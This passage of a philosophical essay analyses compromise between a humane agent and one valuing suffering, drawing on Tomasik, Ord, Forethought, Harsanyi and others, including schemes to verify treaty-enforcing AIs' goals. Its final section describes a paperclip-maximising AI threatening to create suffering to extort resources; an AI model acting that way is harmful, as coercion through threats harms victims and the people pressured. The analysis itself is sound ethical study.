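Dividing by $1 + hk$ puts it in the form used before, with $m = h/(1 + hk)$. The product $mk$ is $hk/(1 + hk)$, which approaches 1 as $h$ grows but never reaches it. If $k$ is 10 and $h$ is 1, $mk$ is about 0.91. This kind of spite therefore brings the two agents closer to exact opposition but can't take them past it. Mutual disuse could become the best deal only if the cruel agent also hated good lives for some reason other than that the humane agent wants them.

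Spite is also a recognised cause of ordinary wars. *Chris Blattman on the five reasons wars happen* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022) lists five kinds of explanation for war that Blattman finds in the social sciences, including intangible incentives such as an intrinsic desire for revenge. The others, such as uncertainty and commitment problems, can stop two sides from reaching a deal that would help both, whereas a strong enough desire for revenge can mean that no such deal exists.

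### What the linear model leaves out

In the model, each unit of flourishing or suffering counts the same, however much there already is. Levine considers a linear utility function unsuitable for large stakes, and the stakes here are very large. Tomasik gives the example of an agent that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. It would rather have an even chance of all the matter in the universe than be sure of half, because the gamble is worth twice as much to it. Suppose that the humane agent and the paperclip maker both valued their shares in this way. A war would be worth as much to each as a certain share of 57%. They can't both have that much, so no fixed split would be better than war for both, even though neither minds what the other does. They could still avoid a war by tossing a coin for everything, which destroys nothing and would be worth as much to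 each as a certain share of 71%. But the loser would have to hand over everything without a fight.

Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. With diminishing returns, the range of splits that both agents prefer to fighting widens instead. If the value of a share were its square root, each agent would accept anything above 20% rather than fight. Assuming that value is linear also leaves out differences within each side's values. For example, a cruel agent might care more about some kinds of suffering than others, which could give the two something to trade.

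The model keeps the weights $k$ and $m$ fixed, whatever the agents do to each other. Levine found that fixed weights could not explain even the ultimatum game. Players spiteful enough to explain the number of rejections should also have demanded more for themselves than they did. His data fit better if people care less about the payoffs of someone they believe to be spiteful. A cruel agent that reacted the same way might come to hate flourishing more during a hostile negotiation, and the range could close before the two reached a deal.

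The model also assumes that the only alternative to a deal is a war that destroys a fixed share of the resources. If the humane agent could instead destroy everything on its own, then with $k = 10$ and $m = 0$ it would refuse any deal worth less to it than an empty universe. The cruel agent would still prefer a little suffering to none. With both agents' values unchanged, the possible deals that use all the resources would have between 0 and 9% suffering, compared with about 41% when war was the only alternative.

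## When can such agents still reach a deal?

A cruel agent and a humane agent stop being exact opposites as soon as the cruel one also wants something that the humane one doesn't mind. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling makes a similar point about coercion. If nothing pleased us more than an enemy's pain, and nothing pained him more than our satisfaction, neither side would have reason to bargain. A bargain becomes possible when his pain pleases us little compared with what he can do for us.

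Exact opposition is therefore rare, but that doesn't guarantee a deal worth having. In the two-agent model, a deal with an equally strong rival that was indifferent to flourishing still gave about two fifths of all resources to suffering. Whether the humane agent can do better depends on what else the cruel agent wants and on what exactly would satisfy its desire for suffering.

### Giving up what matters least

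Tomasik imagines two movements racing to build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's. The winner would control the future. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while the animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if it means losing most wild habitats. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0 and has an even chance of winning, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for both.

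They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species and add robots and simulated animals that don't suffer. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists might find this about 60% as good as complete victory. Each side would then get 60 for certain instead of 50 on average.

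On a graph with one side's value on each axis, the average results of fighting lie on a straight line between the two victories. The possible compromises lie on a curve that bows outward from this line, because each side can give up first what matters least to it. Tomasik illustrates the curve with the formula

$$E = 100 - \frac{W^2}{100},$$

where $E$ is the value to the ecologists and $W$ the value to the welfarists. The welfarists' first 10 points cost the ecologists only 1 point, while their last 10 cost 19. A weaker side can gain too. If the welfarists had only a 20% chance of winning, fighting would be worth 20 to them and 80 to the ecologists. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, would give them about 34 and 88.

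Tomasik is too optimistic in expecting such a curve whenever two sets of values are not "complete polar opposites", as one of his own footnotes shows. An agent that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples are not opposites, since neither minds what the other makes. But if both value their products in proportion to the quantity, the possible compromises lie on the straight line. An agent with a two-thirds chance of winning everything would be just as happy with two thirds of the resources, so a deal saves the two agents only what they would lose by fighting. The humane and cruel agents are in the same position as long as they can only divide resources between flourishing and suffering.

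Trading resources could make a compromise slightly better for both agents. Tomasik suggests that an agent that runs happy simulations might need stars for energy, while a paperclip maker needs planets for their iron, so they could trade. But trading with an agent that values suffering would also help that agent produce suffering more efficiently. If the humane agent considers a unit of suffering ten times as bad as a unit of flourishing is good, it should refuse unless the trade brings it more than ten units of flourishing for each extra unit of suffering.

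### Paying for something else

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two colleagues who disagree about a gun control bill. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a charity that opposes the bill, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to one that supports it. The donations would more or less cancel out. Both think well of Oxfam, so they agree to send it the whole $2,000. They still hold opposite views on guns, but they can trade because they agree on another issue.

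The arrangement can work even if the two donations don't cancel exactly. Suppose each donor thinks their own charity is twice as effective as the other's. Each then believes that the two donations together would do as much good as giving $500 to their own charity. Both should still prefer that the combined $2,000 go to Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own charity.

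Some evidence suggests that people would accept such trades. Pelc (2025), in an early draft of *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, reports two survey experiments with about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Large majorities were open to deals in which opposing donors redirect their money to a neutral cause, even when the issue was abortion. But people with stronger views were less willing, and respondents were no more willing when the other side was more committed, although Pelc's model predicted they would be. Survey answers are weaker evidence than completed trades. Ord mentions a website, Repledge, that was meant to cancel out donations to Republicans and Democrats in 2012, but it closed before anyone could trade, presumably because of legal uncertainty.

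If a humane agent and a cruel agent both valued knowledge, they could agree to redirect resources to it. They could also make a deal without a shared interest. Ord points out that a vegetarian could pay people to stop eating meat, and a humane agent could likewise offer a cruel one something that only the cruel one wants.

Suppose the cruel agent also likes shrines to itself, and values a unit of resources spent on them half as much as a unit spent on suffering. As before, the agents are equally strong, a war would destroy a fifth of everything, and the cruel agent doesn't mind flourishing. War is worth 0.4 to the cruel agent, so it would accept a deal that spends slightly more than 80% of the resources on shrines and none on suffering. The humane agent would have almost 20% left for flourishing, which is worth nearly 0.2 to it, compared with −3.6 for war.

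If the cruel agent values shrines only 0.3 times as much as suffering, even a universe full of them isn't enough. But it would accept about 14% suffering and 86% shrines, which is worth about −1.4 to the humane agent. In general, let $v$ be the value of a unit of shrines to the cruel agent, relative to a unit of suffering. Replacing one unit of suffering takes $1/v$ units of shrines. One of these can use the resources that would have gone to suffering, and the rest must come from flourishing. The humane agent gains if

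$$\frac{1}{v} - 1 < k, \quad \text{or} \quad v > \frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the weight it gives to suffering, as in the two-agent model. With $k = 10$, it should buy shrines for any rival that values them more than one eleventh as much as suffering.

The calculation assumes that the cruel agent always wants more shrines. If it wanted only one, the humane agent would gain very little by offering more. The same problem can arise as an agent gets richer. According to *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches the long-term effects of advanced AI, very wealthy people will spend most of their resources on whichever of their preferences is slowest to be satisfied. Someone who wants comfort, safety and the suffering of others might give up the suffering in exchange for the other two while he is poor. Once he had all the comfort and safety he could use, the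 humane agent would have nothing left to offer him.

Some agents may also resent the offer. Tomasik notes that people seem to become less willing to compromise on a sacred value when someone offers them money, but more willing when the other side gives up a sacred value of its own. An agent that considers the torment of sinners a matter of justice might see an offer of shrines as a bribe.

### Would an imitation do?

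Some of Tomasik's ecologists may only want to watch wildlife. They could be content with lifelike robots whose suffering is switched off when a predator eats them, or with a simulation that leaves out whatever computations produce suffering. Others would refuse these substitutes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Tomasik cites, likes knowing that there are predators in his woods even when he doesn't see them, and says "robot beasties" would satisfy him less.

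Cruel agents could differ in the same way. One that wants to see suffering could be satisfied with actors or puppets. One that wants to believe that others suffer is harder to satisfy, because it can't enjoy what it knows is an imitation, but it might agree to forget that the suffering is fake. According to Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), digital people, and perhaps eventually biological ones, will be able to choose their own beliefs precisely. A religious zealot, for instance, could make himself incapable of doubt. Similarly, a sadist that cared only about its own satisfaction could accept a universe without victims if it also got an unshakeable belief that they existed.

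An agent that wants the suffering itself would turn down an imitation, just as a mother would refuse to trade her child's safety for a lasting belief that the child is safe. Nobody knows how many human sadists an imitation would satisfy, because nobody knows whether they want the suffering itself.

Imitations might suffer too. Tomasik suspects that robot animals would still suffer to some degree, because they would have to cope with the world as real animals do. A film of someone in pain feels nothing, but a sadist might want a victim that pleads, remembers yesterday and tries to escape. The more of these things an imitation has to do, the harder it is to be sure that it feels nothing.

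Uncertainty about consciousness could make a deal easier, because the agents may disagree about what suffers. Suppose the cruel agent is convinced that a certain simulation suffers, while the humane agent is convinced that it doesn't. Both would be glad for the cruel agent to fill its share with copies of that simulation. Ord notes that differences in belief can motivate trade just as differences in taste do, as when investors disagree about a stock's future price. But one of the agents must be wrong, and if it is the humane one, it has agreed to real suffering on an enormous scale.

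### Goods that serve two views

The same resources can sometimes satisfy two sets of values at once. Forethought calls the result a "hybrid good" and gives the example of people who value bliss and people who value wisdom creating a society whose members have both. If these members were 90% as blissful as minds designed only for bliss and 90% as wise as minds designed only for wisdom, each side would get 90% of what it could get by controlling everything. Dividing the resources equally would give each side 50%.

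A deal can also work well without hybrid goods if one side is easy to satisfy. People with ordinary moral views might be content with a wonderful Milky Way and let total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, have every other galaxy within reach. Both sides would get nearly everything they want.

Forethought expects much smaller gains when both views are linear in resources, like those of the agents in the model, and don't discount the distant future. Neither side will then be content with one galaxy, because more resources are always better by its standard. Each side also wants matter arranged to yield the most value per unit, which is likely to require a very specific arrangement. For example, minds designed for the greatest possible bliss may have little room for wisdom. If the best hybrid were only 40% as good as the ideal by each side's standard, both would do better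 by splitting the resources equally and pursuing their own ideals separately.

For flourishing and suffering, the obvious hybrid would be a life of great achievement and great pain. Suppose that using all the resources for such lives produced 0.8 units of flourishing and 0.4 of suffering. Dividing the resources to get the same amount of suffering would leave only 0.6 for flourishing. With $k = 10$, the hybrid is worth −3.2 to the humane agent and the division −3.4. The hybrid is only slightly better because it contains just as much suffering. A cruel agent would also most want minds in the most extreme suffering, and those minds probably can't flourish much at all.

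Hybrid goods are more useful when they involve the cruel agent's other interests. If it would be happy for people to live in its shrines, the humane agent could fill them with good lives, and the 80% of resources the cruel agent spent on shrines would also support flourishing.

Forethought also describes a "narcissism of small differences". Two people who care about worship but follow different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because no single act of worship can serve both gods. Humane and cruel agents have a similar problem. Both care above all about what minds feel, so either would find it easier to trade with a paperclip maker than with the other.

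### Small shares and lotteries

How much suffering the cruel agent insists on also depends on how quickly additional suffering loses value to it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example with the United States and China. Each starts with 10 units of resources and has an even chance of dominating the world, in which case it would get 10,000 units and the other would get 1. If each power cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so that going from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 10,000, the gamble is worth no more to it than a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal division would give it 5,000.

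A cruel agent with the same attitude would take 1% of the resources for suffering rather than gamble. If the other 99% went to flourishing, a humane agent with $k = 10$ would value the outcome at 0.89, not far below its value of 1 for a universe full of flourishing. The amount of suffering could still be astronomical.

Agents with increasing returns, by contrast, prefer to gamble on winning everything. The table compares three cruel agents that differ only in how the value they place on suffering grows with its amount $s$. The odds and the losses from war are the same as before.

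| Value of suffering to the cruel agent | Smallest certain share it accepts | Smallest chance of getting everything it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{s}$ (diminishing returns) | 20% | 45% |
| $s$ (linear) | 40% | 40% |
| $s^2$ (increasing returns) | 57% | 32% |

A humane agent with $k = 10$ and linear values would allow at most 41.8% in either column. It therefore can't agree on a fixed share with the third agent, but it can agree on a lottery with odds anywhere from 32% to 41.8%. That range is much wider than the range of deals with the linear agent because war is especially damaging to an agent with increasing returns. If war destroys a fifth of the resources, victory is worth 36% less to it. The lottery would still carry about a one-in-three chance that suffering fills the universe, compared with an even chance in a war that suffering fills four fifths of it.

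The linear agent is the hardest to deal with if real suffering is all it wants. It rejects shrines and imitations, never has enough, and gains nothing from a lottery that it couldn't get from a fixed share. Its goals aren't exactly opposed to the humane agent's as long as it doesn't mind flourishing, but the only deals left fall in the narrow range from the two-agent model.

### Keeping the bargain

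These deals work only if both sides keep them. In Pelc's surveys, doubt about whether the other side would keep its word was the main practical worry. Ord distinguishes two kinds of trust that a trade needs. Factual trust is confidence that the other party is doing what it promised. Regular checks can help, as can a deposit that a party loses if it cheats. Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other party wouldn't have done the same thing without the deal. A vegetarian who pays a friend to give up meat gains nothing if the friend was about to give it up anyway, and no contract can rule that out. Payment can also encourage the behaviour it is meant to stop, if people start eating meat in the hope of being paid to quit. Ord thinks people would stop making such offers if the offers did more harm than good. A cruel agent could similarly exaggerate its appetite for suffering to get more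 in return for giving it up.

Two agents powerful enough to divide the universe would have no court to enforce a deal between them. Forethought claims in *Convergence and Compromise* that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could make contracts "iron-clad". *Persistent Path-Dependence* suggests that the parties could train an AGI whose goal is to enforce their treaty and give it enough power to do so. They would keep copies of it in many places to make it hard to destroy. The working versions would learn and change over time, so the parties would occasionally reload the original to check that its successors still had the same goal. Each side would also have to verify that all of the other's military and police AI systems were loyal to the treaty. This depends on a future ability to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings, which Forethought considers possible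 in principle.

Forethought's 2026 essay takes a more doubtful view. It suggests that rivals could grow at the same pace, each ready to retaliate if the other got ahead. This works only if each can observe the other's strength, no single betrayal can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. But one side might be able to build a decisive technology in secret. Each side could also install an AI system that would punish its own side for breaking the deal, but the other side would have to verify that the system would do this. A third option is for both sides to jointly build an AI-controlled force to enforce the deal. The essay leans towards the view that some mixture of these methods would work, but concedes that leaders may find them too strange and untested to rely on.

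Distance makes deals harder. Tomasik calculates that messages from the edge of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, would take 55 million years to reach its centre. Inspectors could travel to distant galaxies as signals, but the local rulers might destroy them. He thinks it would be easier to settle everything before the first spacecraft leave, either by assigning regions to each side or by sending out systems that already pursue the agreed compromise. He considers it very difficult, though, for those systems to keep their goals for billions of years while continuing to learn. The stored copies in Forethought's scheme are meant to solve this problem, but nobody has tested such a scheme even over a few decades.

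A treaty about suffering would also require inspectors to recognise suffering, which is harder than counting missiles. To find hidden victims, they might have to examine every large computer and know which computations are conscious. The cruel agent would worry that the suffering it had bargained for was an imitation. An enforcer with a mistaken theory of consciousness could protect vast suffering that neither it nor the humane agent recognised.

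The agents could limit the damage from such mistakes by making the deal temporary. Forethought's 2026 essay discusses agreements that the parties renegotiate after a fixed period, and agreements that lapse if a future AI model judges that they were unwise. But whichever side is stronger when a deal expires can demand better terms, so both have an incentive to build up their strength beforehand, and the deal may collapse early. A permanent deal removes that incentive, but the agents would have to settle its terms before they could be sure which minds can suffer.

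## Should a wish for suffering count in a fair compromise?

Two agents decide whether to accept a deal based on what they want and how they would fare in a war, but their acceptance doesn't make the deal fair. A traveller and a robber may both prefer splitting the traveller's money to fighting over it, but nobody thinks the robber has a right to half. Similarly, the humane agent might let the cruel one have part of the universe without thinking that a wish for suffering deserves any weight.

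Kappel (2018), in *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise*, distinguishes pragmatic reasons to compromise, such as keeping the peace, from principled ones. In his example, Adele has the better view about some policy and the authority to impose it. Betty disagrees but will accept her decision. Adele needs nothing from Betty, so any reason she has to move towards Betty's position must be principled. The philosopher Simon May argues that she has none, because if her policy is the best all things considered, a different policy can't also be the best. Kappel replies that the disagreement is one of the things to consider, so respect for Betty could make a middle policy the best overall.

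Suppose the humane agent is so strong that it can't lose a war. If it would still owe the cruel agent some suffering, out of respect for a different view, then a wish for suffering has moral weight. If it would owe nothing, then any concessions it makes to an equally strong cruel agent are purely pragmatic.

### Harsanyi's exclusion

Utilitarians find it hard to say that a fair compromise would owe nothing to someone who wishes for suffering, because they count everyone's satisfaction equally. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, retells an example by the economist Amartya Sen about a society of two people. The government can either tax the richer one to help the poorer one, or let the poorer one torture the richer one for pleasure. Sen supposes that each person ends up with the same utility either way. If utility is all that matters, the tax and the torture are then equally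 good.

The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi avoided this result. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), he argued that social utility, the total that a utilitarian tries to maximise, must leave out antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of malice. The sadist still belongs to the moral community, and his health and comfort matter as much as anyone's. If the cruel agent wants both suffering and shrines to itself, Harsanyi's rule counts its wish for shrines but not its wish for suffering.

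Harsanyi also wanted to correct preferences that rest on mistakes. In his *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, a man with pneumonia asks for the wrong medicine because he thinks it is the better one, and Harsanyi counts the preference the man would have if he knew the facts. This test would discard a wish to see someone punished when the person wishing it wrongly believes he is guilty. But it would keep the sadism of someone who knows exactly what his victim feels, so excluding sadism takes a separate rule.

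A milder rule would give malicious satisfaction less weight instead of none, but Chang points out that this fails if there are enough malicious people. Suppose that persecuting one person gives each member of a hostile crowd 1 unit of satisfaction and causes the victim 1,000 units of suffering. The persecution increases total utility once the crowd has more than 1,000 members. If malicious satisfaction counts for a tenth as much, the crowd needs more than 10,000 members, which is still possible. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought such cases too fantastic to test a moral theory, since no actual Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh their suffering. Chang answers that enough people can make up for a lack of intensity. In a future where software has feelings, a cruel agent could create the crowd by copying a mind that enjoys the persecution.

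### Two ways to launder preferences

The political philosopher Robert Goodin calls the removal of objectionable preferences "laundering". *Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 1995) addresses the problem that utility alone doesn't distinguish between feeding a starving person and indulging his sadism. The usual solution is to give potential victims rights. A right not to be tortured prevents the torture, but the sadist's pleasure still counts as a reason for it, even though that reason is outweighed. Laundering excludes the pleasure before anyone weighs the reasons.

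In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, Goodin argues that the difference matters because officials insult people when they treat others' contempt for them as a legitimate consideration. He suggests that parliaments, which already forbid members to abuse one another, could also forbid racist arguments in debate. He admits that members could still vote for racist reasons and that the rule would be little more than a polite fiction, but he thinks it would protect people's dignity.

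As Chang explains, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what a person himself gets to enjoy, from external preferences, about what others get. He wanted utilitarians to ignore external preferences because counting them makes a person's prospects depend on how much other people like him, which he called a form of double counting. H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving external preferences out is undercounting, since it denies equal concern to the people who hold them.

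Dworkin's rule excludes both agents' wishes about others, because the humane agent's wish for them to flourish is as external as the cruel agent's wish for them to suffer. The rule counts mainly what the inhabitants of the universe want for themselves, and hardly any of them would want to be tormented. It therefore leads to much the same result as Harsanyi's rule without requiring anyone to decide which motives are wicked. However, it also ignores a great deal of kindness, whereas Harsanyi kept people's concern for family and friends in his total.

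### The case for counting it

Anyone who applies Harsanyi's rule has to judge motives. A worker who wants a colleague's pay cut to the level of her own could be envious or could believe in equal pay. Harsanyi's list also includes resentment, which a slaveholder could cite to dismiss what his slaves wanted. In *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, Heath (1988) objected even to Harsanyi's milder filter, which set aside choices made rashly or in strong excitement, because he considered it inconsistent and potentially hostile to liberty. A filter for malice would be more dangerous if abused, because a government could call its opponents malicious and stop counting what they want.

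Retribution is the hardest case because many people want wrongdoers to suffer, and a rule that excluded this wish would override a sincere and widespread moral conviction. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* separates spite, envy and malice from the punishment of people who violate social norms, which it treats as prosocial. But if the rule allows retribution, a cruel agent can claim to be punishing wrongdoers. Goodin warns that "principled malevolence" would survive even when people try to set aside their selfish and hostile wishes to make decisions together.

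*When Is It Hard to Compromise?* (Räikkä, 2025) distinguishes preferences from judgements. Someone who wants Italian food for dinner needn't think that everyone should want it, but a doctor who thinks one medicine is best for a patient has to think that a colleague who disagrees is mistaken. Sadism resembles the taste in food. A belief in retribution resembles the doctor's judgement, because others can dispute it, for example by showing that the accused is innocent or the penalty out of proportion. That is a reason to hear retributive people out, but not to count the strength of their feelings in the compromise. Most of them would be happiest with a world without crime, where nobody would have to suffer.

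These arguments don't explain why a powerful cruel agent would agree to have its main wish ignored. Goodin suggests that people accept such rules partly because the same rules protect them from the hostility of others. He concedes that this doesn't explain why majorities tolerate rules protecting minorities whose restraint they will never need, which he attributes to moral principle. The cruel agent may have no such principle. Because the humane agent bears it no malice, the exclusion would deny the cruel agent what it most wants without protecting it from anything. Harsanyi's rule can guide a judge, or a designer deciding what an AI system should promote, but it gives the cruel agent no reason to stop fighting.

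### What a weighted sum does

Suppose someone decides to count the wish for suffering after all and add it to the wish for flourishing. Let $U$ be the humane agent's utility function and $-U$ the cruel agent's, so that the two are exactly opposed. If flourishing gets weight $a$ and suffering the remaining $1-a$, the total is

$$W = aU + (1-a)(-U) = (2a-1)U.$$

If the humane agent's utility $U$ has weight $a = 0.6$ and the cruel agent's utility $-U$ has weight 0.4, the total is $0.2U$. This ranks all outcomes exactly as $U$ does, so the cruel agent has no influence despite having 40% of the weight. At $a = 0.5$ the total is zero for every possible world, so none ranks above another. At $a = 0.4$ the total is $-0.2U$, and the top-ranked world is the one the humane agent considers worst. A weighted sum of exactly opposed preferences therefore either adopts one agent's ranking in full or ranks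 all worlds equally.

If a lottery gave each agent control of the universe with a probability equal to its weight, a cruel agent with a weight of 10% would have a one-in-ten chance of creating hell. A lottery seems fairer to minorities than maximizing a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, but it can be much worse for the victims.

The tipping point of one half also depends on how the utilities are scaled. In the two-agent model from earlier, the agents had the utility functions $U_H = f - ks$ and $U_C = s - mf$, where $f$ and $s$ are the shares of resources used for flourishing and suffering. The weighted sum is

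$$W = \big(a - (1-a)m\big)f + \big((1-a) - ak\big)s.$$

It puts all the resources into whichever use has the larger positive coefficient, or leaves them unused if both coefficients are negative. The table shows the results for $k = 10$.

| Cruel agent's attitude to flourishing | All suffering | Nothing used | All flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent ($m = 0$) | $a$ below 1/12 | never | $a$ above 1/12 |
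| Exactly opposed ($m = 0.1$) | $a$ below 1/11 | never | $a$ above 1/11 |
| Hates it as much as the humane agent hates suffering ($m = 10$) | $a$ below 1/11 | $a$ from 1/11 to 10/11 | $a$ above 10/11 |

In the second row, the agents are exactly opposed, but the tipping point is one eleventh because the cruel agent's utility changes by only 0.1 when the humane agent's changes by 1. Multiplying the cruel agent's utilities by ten would bring the tipping point back to one half without changing that agent's preferences, so "equal weight" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale for each agent's utilities.

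Boot (2020), in *Compromise Between Incommensurable Ethical Values*, argues that for some pairs of values, no amount of one equals any amount of the other, so any compromise between them is partly arbitrary. When a government weighs total welfare against equal distribution, a slightly different weight may lead to a slightly different policy. When two agents want exactly opposite things, a slightly different weight could change the outcome from the best possible world to the worst.

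### Combining the preferences of many people

Some proposals for aligning AI would have a system promote the combined preferences of many people. Suppose everyone's utilities are on the same scale, and out of a hundred people, 99 have the utility function $U$ while one sadist has $-U$. The average is $0.99U - 0.01U = 0.98U$, so the system would do what the 99 want, and its designers wouldn't need to identify the sadist.

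This protection disappears if the system counts differences in intensity without adjusting them. If one fanatic's preferences count as 100 times stronger than anyone else's, the total for the same hundred people is $99U - 100U = -U$. Designers could prevent this by giving everyone the same range, for instance by setting each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Everyone would then have equal influence, even if some cared more about the result.

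Scaling everyone's utilities to a common range does not protect a victim if most people are indifferent to what happens to them. Suppose a thousand people share a system that maximizes their total utility, and 30 of them would mildly enjoy seeing one person tormented. Each of the 30 gains 0.05, while the victim falls from 1 to 0. If nobody else cares, the torment adds 1.5 and subtracts 1, so the system should arrange it. Mild cruelty towards a few people is a greater danger here than exact opposition among large groups. Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences would prevent this, and so would a right that no total can override.

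Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes a different way to combine preferences. An AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wished to be, and it would act where these wishes agreed. Many people might lose their malicious wishes in this process, but a well-informed sadist who is happy with himself would keep his. The harm he could do would depend on how much agreement the system required. If it required unanimity, he could stop it from helping anyone, though he couldn't make it torture people.

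### Refusing on principle

People may also reject a deal because they think some things should never be traded. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls such values sacred, and exchanging them for money or other ordinary goods a taboo trade-off. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), he and his colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator. In one version, the administrator could spend $1 million on a transplant to save a boy or on other hospital needs. In another, he had to choose which of two boys would get a transplant.

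People thought better of the administrator if he took a long time to choose between two boys, but worse of him if he took a long time to choose between Johnny and money, even if he ended up saving Johnny. Reading about this taboo choice also made people more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign, as though they needed to reaffirm the value he had questioned. Someone who negotiates over how many minds to torture could therefore lose his own side's support before he offers anything.

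Experimental evidence also supports the earlier point that offering money for a sacred value can backfire. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) presented hypothetical peace deals to Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. The deals required them to give up something many held sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Among those who did hold it sacred, adding material benefits increased anger and support for violence. Opposition softened when the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

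Sacred values don't rule out all trade between moral opponents. In the first of Pelc's donation surveys, 86% of respondents agreed to redirect the money to a charity when the opposing causes were the two main parties, and 73% agreed when they were the two sides of the abortion debate. Pelc ran the second survey only on Democrats and Republicans, in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, and replaced the charity with public park conservation to make the deal less attractive. Even so, 83% agreed, as did 78% of strong partisans.

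Only 4% of those asked about party donations, and 12% of those asked about abortion, gave betrayal of their beliefs as their main reason to hesitate. People were less willing if they first read that members of Congress trade votes, although Pelc had expected this to make them more willing. The effect was concentrated among people who judged actions by rules, with no sign of it among those who judged them by consequences.

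We can't infer from these results how people would respond to a deal with a cruel agent. The money in the surveys was imaginary, and nobody had to help a cause they abhorred. Both donors stopped paying to oppose each other and supported something harmless instead. The closest equivalent is a deal in which the cruel agent spends its share on shrines. People would have to concede much more in a deal that reserves part of the universe for torture.

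### Complicity and the people who would suffer

Bernard Williams described a similar choice in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). A traveller called Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty prisoners. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thought that Jim should probably accept, but he objected that utilitarians find the choice too easy because they ignore the idea that each of us is more responsible for what we do ourselves than for what others do because we refused.

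The humane agent would be even more deeply involved than Jim, because making the treaty last would require it to help build an enforcement system that stops anyone who tries to rescue the victims. The philosopher Avishai Margalit calls agreements that establish or maintain a regime of cruelty and humiliation "rotten compromises" and thinks we should never make them. He also describes a better kind, in which each side accepts that the other's claim is legitimate. As Boot recounts, Margalit's example is Abraham buying a burial plot, where the seller asks for 400 pieces of silver, Abraham offers 300, and they meet halfway. The humane agent can't compromise this way, because it doesn't think the cruel agent has a legitimate claim to anyone's suffering.

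The opposing argument is that refusing to compromise also has victims. In the earlier examples, a war between equals leads to suffering in 40% of the universe on average, while a cruel agent with a moderate liking for shrines would settle for about 14%. An agent that rejected this deal to avoid complicity would leave others to endure almost three times as much suffering on average.

However, this argument doesn't support every deal that the humane agent would prefer to war. If the cruel agent wants nothing but suffering, a typical deal puts 41% of the universe into suffering and the rest into flourishing, while a war puts an average of 40% into each. Those who suffer get nothing in return for the deal, because the extra good lives belong to other beings.

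The victims of a deal with a cruel agent would also have agreed to nothing, and most of them wouldn't exist yet. Outsiders are easy to overlook when both parties welcome a trade, and Ord treats harm to them as a separate question from whether the parties gain. In one of his examples, a man gives up meat in exchange for his friend's donations to fight poverty. The animals and the poor have no say in this trade, but they benefit from it. Räikkä argues that compromises bind people because they enter into them voluntarily. By that standard, a deal with a cruel agent could bind the two parties, but its victims would have no duty to respect it.

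One way to represent the victims is to ask which arrangement someone would choose with an equal chance of being anyone who will exist. Suppose that happy and miserable lives take the same amount of resources. The chance of misery is then 41% under the deal and 50% in a war, so that person would choose the deal. But they would reject the deal with the shrine-loving agent, because the rest of that universe contains only shrines, so everyone there who can feel anything is miserable. The test doesn't represent the victims well, because it favours having 40% of the universe in torment over having 14%.

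It seems better to ask how much suffering there would be with and without the deal. *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (Tomasik, 2013) discusses preferences against suffering that seem infinitely strong. If a victim's wish for torment to stop were that strong, no amount of happiness elsewhere could outweigh it. Someone who thinks it merely very strong can still hold that the humane agent has no right to accept the torment of some in exchange for the happiness of others. On either view, the humane agent should accept only deals that lead to less suffering than refusing would. This allows the deal with shrines but not the one that puts 41% of the universe into suffering. But a cruel agent that knows this rule has a reason to threaten more suffering if the humane agent refuses.

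## How does suffering become a threat in bargaining?

An agent can have a reason to threaten suffering even if it doesn't value suffering. An AI that only wants to make paperclips gains nothing from torture itself, but it may notice that a humane agent would give up a lot of resources to prevent it. If the AI threatens torture, the humane agent refuses, and the AI carries out the threat, the victims suffer just as they would if the AI valued suffering. Such agents may be much more common than agents that value suffering, since taking resources from others helps with almost any goal.

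### Threats and trades

Suppose the humane agent has 50 units of resources and uses them all for flourishing, while a paperclip maker has another 50. As before, the humane agent considers a unit of suffering ten times as bad as a unit of flourishing is good. The paperclip maker demands 20 units and threatens to use 5 of its own to create suffering if the humane agent refuses. If the humane agent hands over the 20 units, it keeps 30. If it refuses and the paperclip maker carries out the threat, the 5 units of suffering cancel the 50 units of flourishing, and the humane agent values the outcome at 0. If the paperclip maker had never existed, the humane agent would have had 50.

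According to Forethought, someone who turns down a trade is no worse off than before the offer, but the target of a threat is likely to wish the threatener had never appeared, whether or not it gives in.

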